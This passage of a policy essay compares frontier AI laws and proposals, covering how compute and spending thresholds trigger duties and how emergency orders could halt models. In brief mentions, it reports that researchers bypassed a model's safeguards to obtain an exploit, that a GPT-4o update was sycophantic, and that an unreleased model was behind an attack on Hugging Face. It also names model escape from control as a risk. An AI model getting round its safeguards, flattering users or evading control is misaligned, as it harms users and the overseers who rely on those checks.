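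New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the amendment, which became law in March 2026, brought New York into line with California. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that some differences remain. For example, developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

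Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as largely modelled on the other two laws, which also require published safety practices and incident reports, but it is the first to require independent safety audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the audits must be annual and that OpenAI endorsed the law. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to American securities law, under which a company must disclose its risks but no official tells investors whether to buy. On its face, the law gives Illinois no power to declare a model good or bad.

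In all three states, compute helps determine who has to explain themselves, and nobody in government decides which models may go on sale. The laws treat internal use mostly as something for a company to assess and report. An employee or an auditor may notice that a model is dangerous, but the state would need another law to stop it.

### When Washington could stop a model

Two federal proposals would go further. One is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill numbered H.R. 9925. It would apply to any developer that has started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and would add duties as the company grows.

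A developer counts as large if, over three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a framework covering its decisions about both release and internal use, and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A developer counts as very large if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. It would also need continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation, which the Department of Commerce would license.

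This organisation would have to judge whether the developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. None of the state laws requires a similar judgment. It is close to the comparison a regulator would make in the screening example and has the same weakness. If a model is worth $2 billion to the public and might cause $1 trillion of damage, the benefits outweigh the risk only if the probability of disaster is below 0.2%. Koessler and colleagues found that estimates of AI risk are not yet reliable enough to settle such a case.

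The verifier could recommend corrections, but only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model, by finding that its development, release or internal use presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does. Both definitions cover only harm that comes about in one of a few ways, such as through help with certain weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The verifier would have to inform the Secretary within 72 hours of finding such a risk.

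An emergency order would work in two steps. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. It would take effect immediately and lapse after 45 days at most. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If both took all the time allowed, the Secretary would have five days left to replace the provisional order with a final one. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

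The order would be much more targeted than a compute threshold, because the Secretary would decide about a model in a particular setting. It could stop further training but let existing customers keep using the model, restrict one group of users, or apply only while a particular safeguard was missing. It would normally extend to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by distillation.

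A weakness of the bill is that officials could raise the amount of compute that brings a developer under the law but could not lower it. Raising it would help exempt harmless models as computing gets cheaper. But if better methods made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

Anthropic's draft bill sets a higher bar for government action. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) links it to a framework that the company published in June. The framework's rules would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and let registered outside evaluators review them regularly. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports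 that developers could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

Under the draft, the government could halt a model only if it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first and defend the order afterwards. The draft protects companies better against mistaken or political orders, but an escaped model could do a lot of damage while the department prepares its case.

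Anthropic would be subject to the law it drafted, so it has an interest in how strict that law is. But its position is stricter than some alternatives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that an evaluator could not block a release under OpenAI's plan from the same month.

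Neither proposal is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee in September, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027. Anthropic's text is a private draft. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were preparing another bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's summary of a Punchbowl report.

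Both proposals would also divide the work between levels of government, with the federal government handling the most dangerous models and the states handling most uses. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning the disclosure, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of this kind of law. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect children, and enforce general laws on fraud or discrimination.

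### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a model without any such law. On 9 June Anthropic released two systems built on the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of trusted organisations working on computer defence. Three days later the Department of Commerce used export controls to impose a restriction on foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to withdraw both systems from everyone.

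Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, this bypass added very little risk. But this account comes from the company whose products the government had stopped, and it does not show what else may have worried officials.

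Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also wrongly stops ordinary programming requests more often. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

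The order was formally a rule on use, because it depended on who the users were, but in effect it banned two systems. When Anthropic restored access, the underlying model was the same, and Fable 5 had changed mainly in its filter, which is part of the system around the model. The case supports step 1, that harm depends on the deployment context. It also shows that a rule aimed at particular users can be as blunt as a rule on models if a company cannot tell its users apart.

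The order also had little basis in existing practice. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented use of laws on the transfer of sensitive technology, because it covered people who only used a model. The Center for American Progress points out that an executive order issued ten days earlier had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. The Institute for Law & AI treats the suspension as a reason for Congress to write a proper procedure.

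The two federal proposals would provide one. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could have kept the models offline for longer than the 19 days they were unavailable, but the Secretary would have needed evidence of an imminent catastrophe and would have had to defend it at a hearing. If weaker models could do the same work, that evidence would have been hard to find. The bill would also bar the rest of the government, including the President, from restricting a model on this ground in any other way. An administration might still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as trade or foreign intelligence.

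### The laws side by side

| Law or proposal | Trigger | When duties begin | What the company must show | Who judges the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | When the developer knows it will pass the threshold | Evaluations, risk reduction, security | The developer; the Commission can make its own evaluation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended purpose or type of product | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | That the system suits its purpose | Usually the provider, for that purpose only |
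| California SB 53 | Above 10^26, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | At the start of training, with a report by release | A framework, risk assessments, incident reports | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | From January 2027 | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the most advanced models | From January 2027 | Published safety practices, incident reports, a yearly audit | The developer and an auditor, but not the state |
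| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26, with more duties for bigger companies | At the start of training, with a report by release | A framework and audit; for the biggest, that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | A licensed verifier; the Secretary of Commerce in an emergency |
| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | Very large models, plus high AI revenue or spending | Regular reviews, plus a report on each new model | Tests, safety plans, incident reports | Registered evaluators; a judge in an emergency |

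In every row that uses compute, the threshold triggers scrutiny but does not decide whether a model may go ahead. Lawmakers have thus mostly accepted that nobody can tell good models from bad ones at the start of a training run, but they have not concluded that training should be unregulated.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make a law's coverage depend on the company rather than the model. For example, they suggest that a law could cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. The law's duties would then apply to all of the company's risky activities, including how it trains, tests, stores and uses its models.

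One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasons is OpenAI's o1, which came out around the time of the SB 1047 veto. Much of its ability came from reinforcement learning and from spending longer on each question, and its small version, o1-mini, was better at mathematics and programming than many much larger models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. They also ask what computation should count when one model writes training data for another, when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, or when a model goes on learning after its release. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, and a company could arrange its training to stay just below the threshold.

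If a law instead applied only when a system showed dangerous behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive, a company would come under it only if it discovered that behaviour, which would give it a reason not to look. A trigger based on spending doesn't depend on what the company discovers, so it doesn't create that incentive.

Some risks also don't belong to any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire a saboteur. It might combine a capable agent that knows no dangerous biology with a weaker model that does. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can suddenly become dangerous because of a failure elsewhere in the business. Medicines don't usually change in this way after they leave the factory, so it makes more sense to regulate them one product at a time.

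Regulating the company would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example, was an update to an existing model. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, a developer might report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. It would also report any decision likely to add a lot of capability or a substantial marginal risk of severe harm, whether or not it called the result a new model.

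Some duties avoid the sorting problem, because a company can vet its staff, protect its secrets and monitor its research computers without anyone deciding which of its models are harmful. The attack on Hugging Face is a good argument for such duties, since the model responsible was never going to be released and several of the failures were in the developer's own oversight.

For other duties, someone still has to decide whether a planned change poses a "substantial marginal risk", using the same imperfect forecasts and tests as before. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say that at least the difficulty would come from the subject and not from a bad legal definition. Leaving that decision until a change is planned also helps because lawmakers would not have to choose a technical test years in advance, and the people making the judgement could examine a particular model.

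The problem also arises when a law uses spending to decide which companies are worth watching. Suppose a company spends $1.2 billion a year and trains 12 models, two of them with more than 10^26 operations. A compute threshold covers those two, while a spending threshold covers all 12, including a small one that turns out to be good at hacking. But if a start-up spends $80 million and distils a model with the same skill, neither rule covers it. Nor does either rule cover a laboratory that trains a specialised model to design viruses, which may need very little money by the standards of the large AI companies.

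Courts and regulators in other fields already treat related companies as one, and the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together, which should make it harder for a developer to evade the rules by splitting its spending between several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that dangerous abilities will spread to developers far behind the leaders. They say they have no very good answer to this beyond heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They doubt that strict rules on possessing or using models with these abilities would work without close international cooperation, and think such rules would threaten personal liberty.

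The American laws partly follow this approach, since several use a company's revenue or spending to decide how many duties it has. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a mixture a sensible intermediate step. But the laws still apply only above a compute threshold, so a rich company whose models all stayed below 10^26 operations would be exempt, however dangerous those models were. The California Legislature partly anticipated this problem. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), it acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk too, and that the state may then need another law.
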